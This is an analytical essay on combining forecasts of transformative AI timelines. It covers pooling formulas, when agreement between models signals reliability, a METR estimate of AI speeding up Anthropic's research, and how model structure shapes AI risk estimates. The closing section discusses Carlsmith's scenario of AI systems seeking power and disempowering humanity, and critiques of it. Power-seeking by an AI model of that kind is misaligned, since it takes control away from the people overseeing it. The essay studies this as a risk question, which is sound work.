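The linear pool also fails to preserve calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that, apart from trivial cases, a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated.

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two forecasters each see independent evidence that is right three times in four. If both forecast 75%, each has evidence favouring the event by 3 to 1, so the combined odds are 9 to 1 and the event happens 90% of the time. The average of the two forecasts is only 75%, which is underconfident because it doesn't account for the independence of their evidence.

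Ranjan and Gneiting correct the bias by passing the linear pool through an adjustable curve. Fitting that curve requires a record of outcomes, which doesn't exist for transformative AI. Evidence from epidemiology suggests that the bias matters less for long-range forecasts. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* that simple linear pools tend to give intervals that are too wide when forecasting outbreaks a few weeks ahead. For longer-range COVID-19 predictions, where the individual models tended to be overconfident, a linear pool that dropped the most extreme values did best. If AI forecasting models are overconfident too, as the errors in recent forecasts suggest, some extra width would help.

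### The 2050 figures

Epoch AI's five models gave transformative AI a 47%, 11%, 8%, 25% and 8% chance of arriving by 2050. Pooling these figures in different ways gives:

| Formula | Equal weights | Epoch AI staff's average weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 20% | 29% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16% | 24% |

Epoch AI published 27% instead of 29% because it averaged fitted curves, which do not pass exactly through the models' own figures. The effect is clearer for 2030, where the published average is 8% but the same calculation from the models' own figures gives 6%. None of those figures is above 8%, and half the weight is on models with lower figures, so the fitting must have raised at least one figure.

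The combined forecast for 2050 is more sensitive to the weights than to the formula, although Epoch AI warned that it was sensitive to both but more so to the formula. Changing the formula lowers the forecast from 29% to 24%, while equal weights lower it to 20% and the weights of individual staff members give forecasts from 16% to 41%. For 2100, the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds both give 51%.

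The warning makes more sense for dates. Epoch AI attributed the sensitivity to the models' very different timelines and long tails. Three of the five medians are later than 2100, and one of those is later than 3000. Even with those three set to their lower bounds of 2100, 2100 and 3000, quantile averaging gives a pooled median of 2102, compared with 2089 for the published linear pool. Moving the median of the semi-informative priors model from 2100 to 2400 would add 84 years, even though both dates are too late to affect any decision now.

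A forecast of "never" causes a worse problem, and of the formulas here, only the linear pool avoids it. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% of the weight to a model in which time horizons level off at 500 hours, so that an Automated Coder never arrives, and the other models give it an 80% chance by 2032. The linear pool gives 72%. Under the geometric mean of odds, the first model's odds are zero, so the pooled probability is zero for every date, however small that model's weight. Quantile averaging gives an infinite date for every percentile.

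Epoch AI also pooled five judgment-based forecasts, and there it used the geometric mean of odds, which gave 57% by 2050. Applying the linear pool to the same forecasts and weights also gives 57%, because all five lie between 40% and 63%. For the models, its reason for averaging probabilities was a standard identity:

P(TAI) = P(model 1's assumptions) × P(TAI given model 1's assumptions) + …

This is the linear pool. People's forecasts already combine several models and other evidence, so Epoch AI pooled them using the method it considered best practice among forecasters.

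### Evidence from resolved questions

Jaime Sevilla, one of Epoch AI's founders, has made the best-known case for using the geometric mean of odds by default. He relied partly on *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to taking their geometric mean, beat averaging the probabilities. Pushing the result away from 50%, a step called extremizing, improved it further. For example, if the pooled odds are 4 to 1, raising them to the power 1.5 gives 8 to 1, and the probability goes from 80% to 89%.

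Sevilla also pointed to a test on 847 resolved Metaculus questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.116 and the average of the probabilities 0.122 when recent forecasts got more weight, compared with 0.130 and 0.138 without that weighting. The geometric mean scored better both times, but weighting by recency improved the forecasts more than changing the formula did. Extremizing did not clearly help on these questions.

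Sevilla also argues that averaging probabilities discards information in extreme forecasts. If one forecaster gives 50% and another gives 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, the arithmetic average is about 25% in all three cases, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, 3% and 1%. Someone who gives a probability of 0.01% presumably has strong evidence, and the pooled forecast should reflect it.

In a simulation described in the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, averaging the logarithms of the odds beat averaging the probabilities across a wide range of settings. Several experts watched the same stream of evidence about an event, but each stopped at a random time, and nobody knew who had watched longest. Forecasts tend to become more extreme as evidence accumulates, so an extreme forecast probably came from someone who watched for longer. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives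 that person more influence.

Evidence from AI forecasters is more mixed. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), averaging in log-odds did not consistently beat a plain average over five runs of the same system, although a failed run hurt it less. If four runs give 95% and a failed one gives 50%, the plain average falls to 86% and the log-odds average only to 91%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a learned linear pool to combine pairs of weaker AI forecasters. In 11 of 16 comparison groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest single forecaster. Because the weights did not have to sum to 1, the pool could also correct a general tendency to forecast too high or too low, which a plain linear pool cannot.

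All this evidence comes from questions that resolved within a reasonable time and that many people or systems answered. It is good evidence about how to pool forecasters' judgments, but it doesn't test how to pool models built on incompatible assumptions.

### Rival models as alternative worlds

The argument for the arithmetic average assumes that one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which. If the models giving 1% and 50% are equally likely to be right, a ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by the date is worth $1 under the first model and $50 under the second, or $25.50 on average. Someone who used the geometric mean of odds would value the ticket at about $9 and lose about $16 on average by selling it at that price. A government with this view of the models should likewise use 25.5% when deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost.

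*Average probabilities, not log odds* also argues that extreme probabilities don't always come from strong evidence. Whether a forecast reflects strong evidence depends on how far it is from the prior, not on how close it is to zero. If a coin is about to be tossed 20 times, someone who knows nothing about it will give each possible sequence about a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who gives one particular sequence a 10% chance has a much less extreme forecast but must have strong evidence for it.

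The geometric mean of odds is also vulnerable to a single bad source. If nine forecasters give 50% and a tenth gives one in a trillion, it falls to 6%, while the arithmetic average is 45%. The arithmetic average has the opposite weakness, as a reader of the same post objected. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the average is 1%, high enough to make a ticket worth buying. The geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million. Forecasters have to judge whether an outlier is a crank or a lone expert before pooling, because no formula can determine this.

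The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Sevilla recommends averaging probabilities when the forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Defenders of the arithmetic average accept that neither formula works when forecasters have independent evidence. In that case the odds should be multiplied, counting the shared prior only once. If two experts both started at 10% and separate evidence took each of them to 25%, the pooled probability should be 50%, which is higher than either forecast.

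| Why the forecasts differ | Formula that fits |
|---|---|
| They assume different structures, and one of them is roughly right | Linear pool |
| People interpret the same evidence differently | Geometric mean of odds |
| People start from the same prior and have independent evidence | Multiply the odds, counting the prior once |
| They are noisy estimates of the same distribution | Quantile averaging |

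Dietrich and List choose between the second and third rows by whether the group's members have the same evidence. If a group has shared all its information, a unanimous 90% should stay at 90%. If each member has different evidence for a high probability, the group has more evidence than any one member, so the pooled figure should be above 90%. AI forecasters mostly look at the same METR measurements and read each other's models, so multiplying their odds, or extremizing, would count the same evidence many times.

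The table doesn't give a clear answer in every case, because forecasters can disagree for several reasons. The AI Futures Project's forecasters and LEAP's experts gave all-things-considered judgments about similar data, which suggests using the geometric mean of odds. But much of their disagreement seems to be about whether the trend will continue, which is a structural question. If only one group is right about that, a forecast halfway between them in log-odds describes neither possibility, and the linear pool is better. The geometric mean suits disagreements within each group, where people broadly share a view of how AI progresses.

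For mixed cases, Howerton and colleagues suggest using one formula within each family of similar forecasts and another across the families. In the simple time-horizon forecasts, for example, the three doubling times gave 37, 40 and 60 months to reach a one-year horizon with steady growth. With each doubling 8% shorter than the last, they gave 27, 29 and 43 months. If the forecaster treats the three doubling times as noisy estimates of one number, averaging the dates within each family gives 46 months for steady growth and 33 for accelerating growth.

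The forecaster should not average 46 and 33 in turn, because the shape of growth is a structural question. Nor can a date be averaged with "never". If the two shapes get 45% of the weight each and a ceiling at 500 hours gets the other 10%, the linear pool gives a 45% chance that the horizon reaches a year in about 33 months, a 45% chance that it takes about 46 months, and a 10% chance that it never does. (A full forecast would also spread each date out to allow for chance and for doubt about the doubling time.)

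## Does agreement between models make a forecast reliable?

When several models give similar dates, the choice of weights and pooling formula hardly matters, and forecasters tend to grow more confident. Whether they should depends on why the models agree. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project took some encouragement from three methods that gave similar dates, but by November it thought its August forecast had been much too slow.

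### Truth from independent lies

The ecologist Richard Levins made the classic case for trusting agreement between models in 1966, in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Every model of a living population simplifies, so a biologist can't tell from one model whether a result reflects nature or the simplification. Levins proposed building several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He used three mathematically different models to argue that species in unpredictable environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions.

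In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt gave robustness a broader meaning than it has in extreme bounds analysis. He called a result robust if several independent ways of measuring or deriving it agree. He also warned about false robustness. Many mathematical models had implied that group selection, in which whole groups compete and some outlast others, is a weak force in evolution. When the biologist Michael Wade reviewed them in 1978, he found that they shared simplifying assumptions that made it look weak.

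Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized Levins's argument in 1993. They pointed out that if one of the models is true, anything all the models predict is also true. But biologists usually know that every model is false, or at least don't know that one is true, and false models can agree on a false prediction. They also asked what it could mean for models of the same system to be independent.

Agreement between imperfect models can still be evidence if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose three methods each have a 60% chance of giving the right year for a milestone, and a wrong method gives one of ten other years at random. If their errors are independent and all three agree, there is a 99.7% chance they are right, because three wrong methods would rarely give the same year.

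If there is also a 10% chance that all three methods rely on a mistaken assumption that leads them to the same wrong year, their agreement raises the probability of being right only from 54%, the figure for a single method, to 66%. If two more such methods also agree, the probability falls to 41%. Five methods this unreliable would seldom all be right at once, so a shared mistake becomes the more likely explanation.

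Lord Kelvin's work on the age of the Earth shows how this can happen. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how he estimated 20 to 40 million years from the planet's heat loss. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin had also calculated, from the energy available to the Sun, that it could have been shining for only tens of millions of years. The two calculations concerned different bodies and used different data, but neither included nuclear processes, which nobody yet knew about.

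### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists have studied this problem closely because dozens of research groups model the same planet, and people want to know how far to trust their agreement. In a 2010 article, *The end of model democracy?*, Reto Knutti questioned the habit of giving each model equal weight. In 2013 he, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman built a family tree of models by comparing their simulated temperature and rainfall patterns. Models from the same centre clustered together, and so did models from different centres that had exchanged code. Australia's ACCESS model, for example, uses an atmosphere component from the UK Met Office.

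Even climate modeling teams that write their own code tend to use similar approximations for processes too small to simulate, such as clouds, and they face the same limits on computing power. Many climate models simulate too much tropical rain south of the equator, and averaging them doesn't remove that error.

A simple formula shows how much correlated errors matter. If N models have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent models:

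N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 3 models are worth | 24 models are worth | Any number of models is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 24 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011 that 24 leading climate models were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent ones. If every pair of models had equally correlated errors, a correlation of less than 0.1 would produce that reduction, so even weak correlation can make most of an ensemble this size redundant.

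The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2011 that agreement among today's climate models doesn't alone show that a prediction is likely to be true, or even that scientists should become significantly more confident in it. Agreement would mean more if scientists had chosen the models to cover the plausible possibilities, or had a record showing that the models are usually right when they agree. Weather forecasters can compile such a record, but climate scientists predicting the end of the century can't, and neither can people forecasting transformative AI. Parker wasn't claiming that the climate projections are wrong, since many of them are supported by other evidence, including basic physics.

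### Three methods in August

The AI Futures Project used three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters for each method without working out the dates they implied, and was struck that the answers were "basically the same". Lifland and colleagues called this "a somewhat encouraging sign" about the robustness of their forecasts, but were still very uncertain.

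They had some reason to be encouraged by the match. Time horizons come from a test suite, uplift partly from staff surveys, and revenue from company finances, so a flaw in METR's tasks would not affect Anthropic's revenue. The match is therefore evidence against large errors specific to one method. But the methods had several other things in common.

The most important assumption the methods shared was the pace of progress. Each method determined only how capable AI must be to reach the milestone, and the same simulation then determined how long that would take. One measure of capability in the model is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into a single score. In the August model, the ECI's current growth rate was 15 points a year.

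Suppose the three methods put the Automated Coder 22, 24 and 26 points away. At 15 points a year, it would arrive in 18, 19 or 21 months, and at 30 points a year, in 9 or 10 months. The methods agree closely at either pace, so their agreement is no evidence about which pace is right.

The correction that lengthened the uplift doubling time from about two months to 3.5 months relied on the same assumption, because it dated Mythos Preview by Anthropic's long-run trend instead of by its actual release date. That is sensible if Mythos Preview was a lucky jump, but if it was an early sign that the trend had steepened, the uncorrected figure was the better estimate of the doubling time in calendar time.

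The methods' closely matching dates were also calculated from one forecaster's parameters, Kokotajlo's. The three authors' overall forecasts differed much more, even though all three used the same model. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, a range of 26 months.

The forecasters were also not independent of one another. Kokotajlo had partly deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt on the doubling time and used Greenblatt's private estimate of uplift. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Todd found that experts, superforecasters and the public had all erred in the same direction over the previous 18 months, so polling more people might not have exposed the problem.

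Kokotajlo counted the AI 2027 scenario as another match. The scenario put the Automated Coder in mid-2027 when slowed to 75% of its original pace, and in early 2028 when slowed to 60%. But that comparison also included an estimate of uplift, and the same group wrote and graded the scenario.

Halstead wrote in August that the team had not updated the model's input data since December, and that a rumoured backlog of improvements to pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. An error in the input data would affect every method at once.

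### METR's estimate in November

METR's assessment drew on evidence that none of the three methods had used. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which covers unreleased models. Since October 2025, that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

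Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

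Some of this acceleration was already visible inside Anthropic in August. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the company's August risk report gave a speed-up of just below 2, though the company thought that figure more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So the acceleration had probably begun by the time the three methods agreed.

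Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold, an outcome to which even Kokotajlo's model forecast had given a chance of less than 4%. The size of the surprise depends on two uncertain numbers, the ratio r of overall progress to its historical rate and the share s of the extra speed that AI causes. A simple estimate of the speed-up due to AI is 1 + s(r − 1).

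| Overall pace relative to history | Speed-up due to AI, if its share is 80% | Speed-up due to AI, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of what would not surprise METR) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (main benchmark estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 (high end of what would not surprise METR) | 2.60 | 2.00 |

At the low end, Greenblatt's forecast was right and the August model was not badly wrong, but at the high end, progress is far ahead of nearly everyone's forecast.

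Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. This doesn't refute METR's estimate, because Anthropic may simply have been further ahead in automating research. DeepMind's position has also become less clear, since Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview published in late November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Still, evidence from a second company can test the estimate in a way that another extrapolation of Anthropic's numbers can't.

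### What to do with a model that missed

One response is to keep the model and discard the simulation runs that don't match the new observation. Lifland and colleagues did this for a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and the remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029.

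Filtering uses the model's full account of feedback, and it can show what else must be true. In the surviving runs, AI usually had better research taste than the team had assumed, matching a median researcher by September. Other people can test that claim. Halstead had already mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

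The result depends on what the filter requires. When the team also required a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because runs that were at 1.2x by then had been accelerating more slowly. Filtering on a single value also treats METR's estimate as more exact than it is.

As an invented example, suppose 70% of the model's runs have AI speeding up progress by about 1.1 times, 26% by about 1.4 times and 4% by 1.7 times or more. Requiring a speed-up of at least 1.7 excludes 96% of the runs. But if METR's evidence were 5% as likely under a speed-up of 1.1 as under 1.7, and 40% as likely under 1.4, Bayes' rule would give the three groups weights of 20%, 58% and 22%. The 1.4 group, which the filter excludes, would then have most of the weight, and the forecast would be later than February 2027.

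Another response is to set the full model aside and extrapolate recent trends directly. Lifland and colleagues tried several:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, filtered to match 1.7x | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
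| Tom Davidson's toy model of AI feedback | during 2027 |
| Employees' reported uplift, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain an explosive feedback loop. The team inferred the earlier milestone from that forecast.

These dates are again fairly close together, but nearly all of the methods depend on METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic, on Anthropic's own data, or on both. Mowshowitz quotes Todd extending Anthropic's automation graph to near-full automation of its research by the end of 2027, "lining up with other methods". But the AI Futures Project also used Anthropic's data on automation levels, so the match is not independent confirmation. The simple extrapolations do have one advantage over the filtered model, which is that most of them leave out any further acceleration from AI, so a mistake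 in modeling that feedback can't be what makes their dates early.

A forecaster could instead keep all the August models and change their weights. This would do little, since it can only shift weight towards the models that gave the observation the highest probability. If three versions had given it chances of 4%, 2% and 1%, equal weights would become 57%, 29% and 14%. The forecaster would then put most weight on a version that had given the observation only a 4% chance. Reweighting can favour a model that predicted the acceleration only if the set already includes one.

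The remaining option is to change the model's structure, where the disagreement is about what caused the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if training compute stays on trend, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double its pace. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays on trend, labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive, because algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour productivity. That might need to rise to about 10 times as the easy ideas run out.

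Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls that AI sped up their work about 12 times. Cotra thought this matched her own estimate surprisingly well, though she called hers very uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the match is misleading. He had earlier used a 7-fold labour speed-up to explain METR's result, and he worked out that this speed-up would imply Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI models.

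OpenAI had asked its researchers about such trade-offs. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing power to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times, which speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. He expects the true effect to be only a little larger. The questions differed, since OpenAI compared two AI models and Anthropic's staff compared AI with their own unaided work.

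Tadepalli's alternative explanation is that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but it did not rule out an increase in experimental compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling experimental compute speeds up progress by 1.24 times with no extra help from AI. In Cotra's simpler calculation, the same doubling would halve the labour speed-up required, from 4–9 times to 2–4.5 times. Outsiders can't settle which explanation is right, because the evidence Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

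Structural uncertainty is even greater beyond the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. Lifland and colleagues treat the step from there to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as more of the same kind of progress. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines usually dispute that step, because they expect a shortage of data from fields outside AI research to delay it. METR's estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks, so it is not evidence about whether such a bottleneck exists.

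People who accept the estimate still draw different conclusions from it. All of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance somewhat below 50%.

### The chance that every model is wrong

Weights that add up to 100% leave no room for a model that nobody has written. Ord and his co-authors worked out a way to allow for this when they studied the risk of rare catastrophes. A scientific report that gives a catastrophe a chance of one in a billion, they argued, gives only the chance that it happens if the report's argument is sound. With X for the event and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is:

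P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

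For timelines, A can stand for "at least one of our models is roughly right", and P(X | A) is the pooled forecast. The table uses a 20% chance that all the models are wrong.

| Pooled forecast from the models | Result if the event has a 10% chance when all the models are wrong | Result if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 6% | 14% |
| 50% | 42% | 50% |
| 90% | 74% | 82% |
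| 99% | 81% | 89% |

The allowance matters most for extreme forecasts. A forecast of 0.1% rises at least twentyfold, while one of 50% may not move. Ord and colleagues considered whether extra uncertainty could just as well lower a probability. It could for a middling forecast, but almost any alternative to a forecast close to zero is higher.

The same formula helps a forecaster choose between filtering a model and replacing it. Suppose that in August a forecaster gave the AI Futures Model an 80% chance of being right. The model implied a 3% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, and the forecaster thought the chance was 20% if the model was wrong. The combined chance was 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 20%, or 6.4%. The second term contributes 4 of those 6.4 points, so after seeing a 1.7-fold speed-up, the forecaster should think it 62.5% likely that the model was wrong. The filtered runs should then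 get 37.5% of the weight, and other methods the rest. Uncertainty in METR's estimates makes the real shift smaller.

Nobody can measure P(not A) exactly, but there is some evidence on how often careful work goes wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and they treat that as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found error rates of around 88%.

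They suggest breaking the question into parts:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation is correct)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so a model can be adequate even if it is false. A forecaster might give an 80% chance that scaling up current methods leads to the milestone, a 70% chance that the model represents that process well enough, and a 95% chance that the code is right. The product is 53%, so the forecaster should put the chance of a serious flaw at nearly half.

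The AI Futures Project has made more than one kind of mistake in its own models. The AI 2027 timelines model had a bug, a calculation error. Until August, the later model left out the time needed to retrain an AI system with better algorithms, which was a modelling error. The project wrote in August that there might be similar things it hadn't thought of yet. Lifland still made a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes than he had for the older model, because the new one had been tested more.

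P(X | not A) is harder to set, and different combinations of it and P(not A) can give the same forecast. Halstead cut the model's probabilities for an Automated Coder to 60% by 2030 and 80% by 2035. Putting an eighth of the weight on "not before 2035" would produce roughly that cut, but so would putting a quarter of the weight on an alternative that gives 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035. Someone who learns only the final numbers can't tell how much Halstead distrusted the model. Forecasters who make this allowance therefore need to state both P(not A) and P(X | not A).

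A planner can sometimes avoid estimating P(X | not A) by calculating how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought that assuming a figure that low would require a substantive argument.

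For a timeline, suppose a government will skip a precaution only if the chance of an Automated Coder by some date is below 5%. Its models put the chance at 1%, but it thinks there is a 20% chance that they are all wrong. It can then skip the precaution only if the chance of an Automated Coder by that date, given that the models are all wrong, is below 21%, since 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. After an episode like November's, a figure that low would be hard to defend for a date more than a few years away.

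Adding models reduces P(not A) only if the new ones can be right when the old ones are wrong. If each model has a 20% chance of error, two independent models are both wrong 4% of the time, but two with the same flaw are both wrong 20% of the time. The physicists who assessed the collider designed their case with this in mind, first arguing that any black holes it made would evaporate. If that was wrong, black holes that didn't evaporate probably couldn't shed their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that have survived cosmic-ray bombardment. Each argument still works if the one before it fails. In August, by contrast, an error in the assumed pace of progress would have affected all three methods at once.

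## How does the choice of model change estimates of AI risk?

A timeline forecasts when a capability will arrive but not how dangerous it will be. To estimate the danger, most analysts list the steps that lead to a catastrophe, give each step a probability and multiply. The result depends heavily on which steps they list. Two people with the same doubts can put the risk at 5% and 77% if one lists what has to go wrong and the other lists what has to go right.

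### Six premises, multiplied

Carlsmith (2021) wrote the best-known model of this kind, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems that nobody meant to put in charge. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.

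His argument has six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
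| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe, in his sense, drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it need not involve extinction.

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that violate one of the premises, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He called the numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and assigning low or high probabilities to the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. He also suspected that such specific visions of the future are usually wrong, and that his friends and colleagues were unusually worried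 about AI.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% without publishing new probabilities for the premises. Earlier timelines can't explain all of that increase, because the product of the six probabilities would rise only to 7.9% even if the first premise were certain. He must also have become more worried about a later premise or about routes outside the six premises.

### What has to go wrong, or what has to go right

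Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he put his own numbers into a three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith's figures there were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares's were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he then described the same beliefs using the six-premise version, he got 69%.

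Most of the gap between the two men's estimates therefore comes from the probabilities they gave each step. But Soares also objected to the structure, arguing that people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith had seen this danger and had also restated his argument as reasons why things will be fine. Soares replied that this changed nothing, because in the restated version any one piece of good luck was still enough to save humanity.

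He argued that a real alternative would list several things that must all go right. His example had three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. He suggested 50%, 75% and 60% as numbers a cautious person might choose, though they were not his own. The table applies those numbers to different model structures. The last column assumes that the three conditions succeed or fail together as far as their probabilities allow.

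| What survival requires | Catastrophe if the conditions are independent | Catastrophe if they go together |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 77.5% | 50% |
| Easy alignment, or both of the others | 17.5% | 25% |
| Any one condition | 5% | 25% |

Every row uses the same probabilities for the conditions. Correlation between the conditions greatly narrows the range of estimates, because a world that handles one problem well probably handles the others well too. Some difference remains, so the analyst still has to work out which failures humanity could survive.

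Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are conjunctive. For example, a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should get a very low probability. He thought an argument should be divided into its natural steps, and that a factor linking several steps should become a premise of its own. He accepted some of the criticism and was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of AI damage may often be worlds where AI goes on to take over. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and when powerful AI arrives, and he doubted that routes outside his premises accounted for more than half of the risk.

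Soares later published a much longer list of things that have to go right, and conceded that it has the opposite weakness. Adding items can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, since a competent world would solve most of the problems on the list. The estimate therefore depends largely on a single judgment about competence, which neither list helps to make.

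### A race between alignment and catastrophe

A chain of premises also leaves out time. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Froolow looked for models of AI catastrophe with explicit steps and probabilities and found eleven, Carlsmith's and ten reviews that kept his structure but changed his numbers. Froolow then surveyed 42 people from online forums that often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. Froolow asked them about a chain like Carlsmith's, but assumed that the AI had been invented and added a step to separate accidents from deliberate misuse.

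In a companion essay on structure, Froolow turned the chain into a race between an out-of-control AI, alignment research and unrelated disasters, such as a pandemic or a lasting totalitarian government. The AI has to pass each of Carlsmith's steps, each of which takes time, and alignment research removes the danger entirely if it finishes first. Froolow simulated the race thousands of times, drawing the dates from the survey but fixing each step's probability at the survey average, so that only the structure changed. The estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

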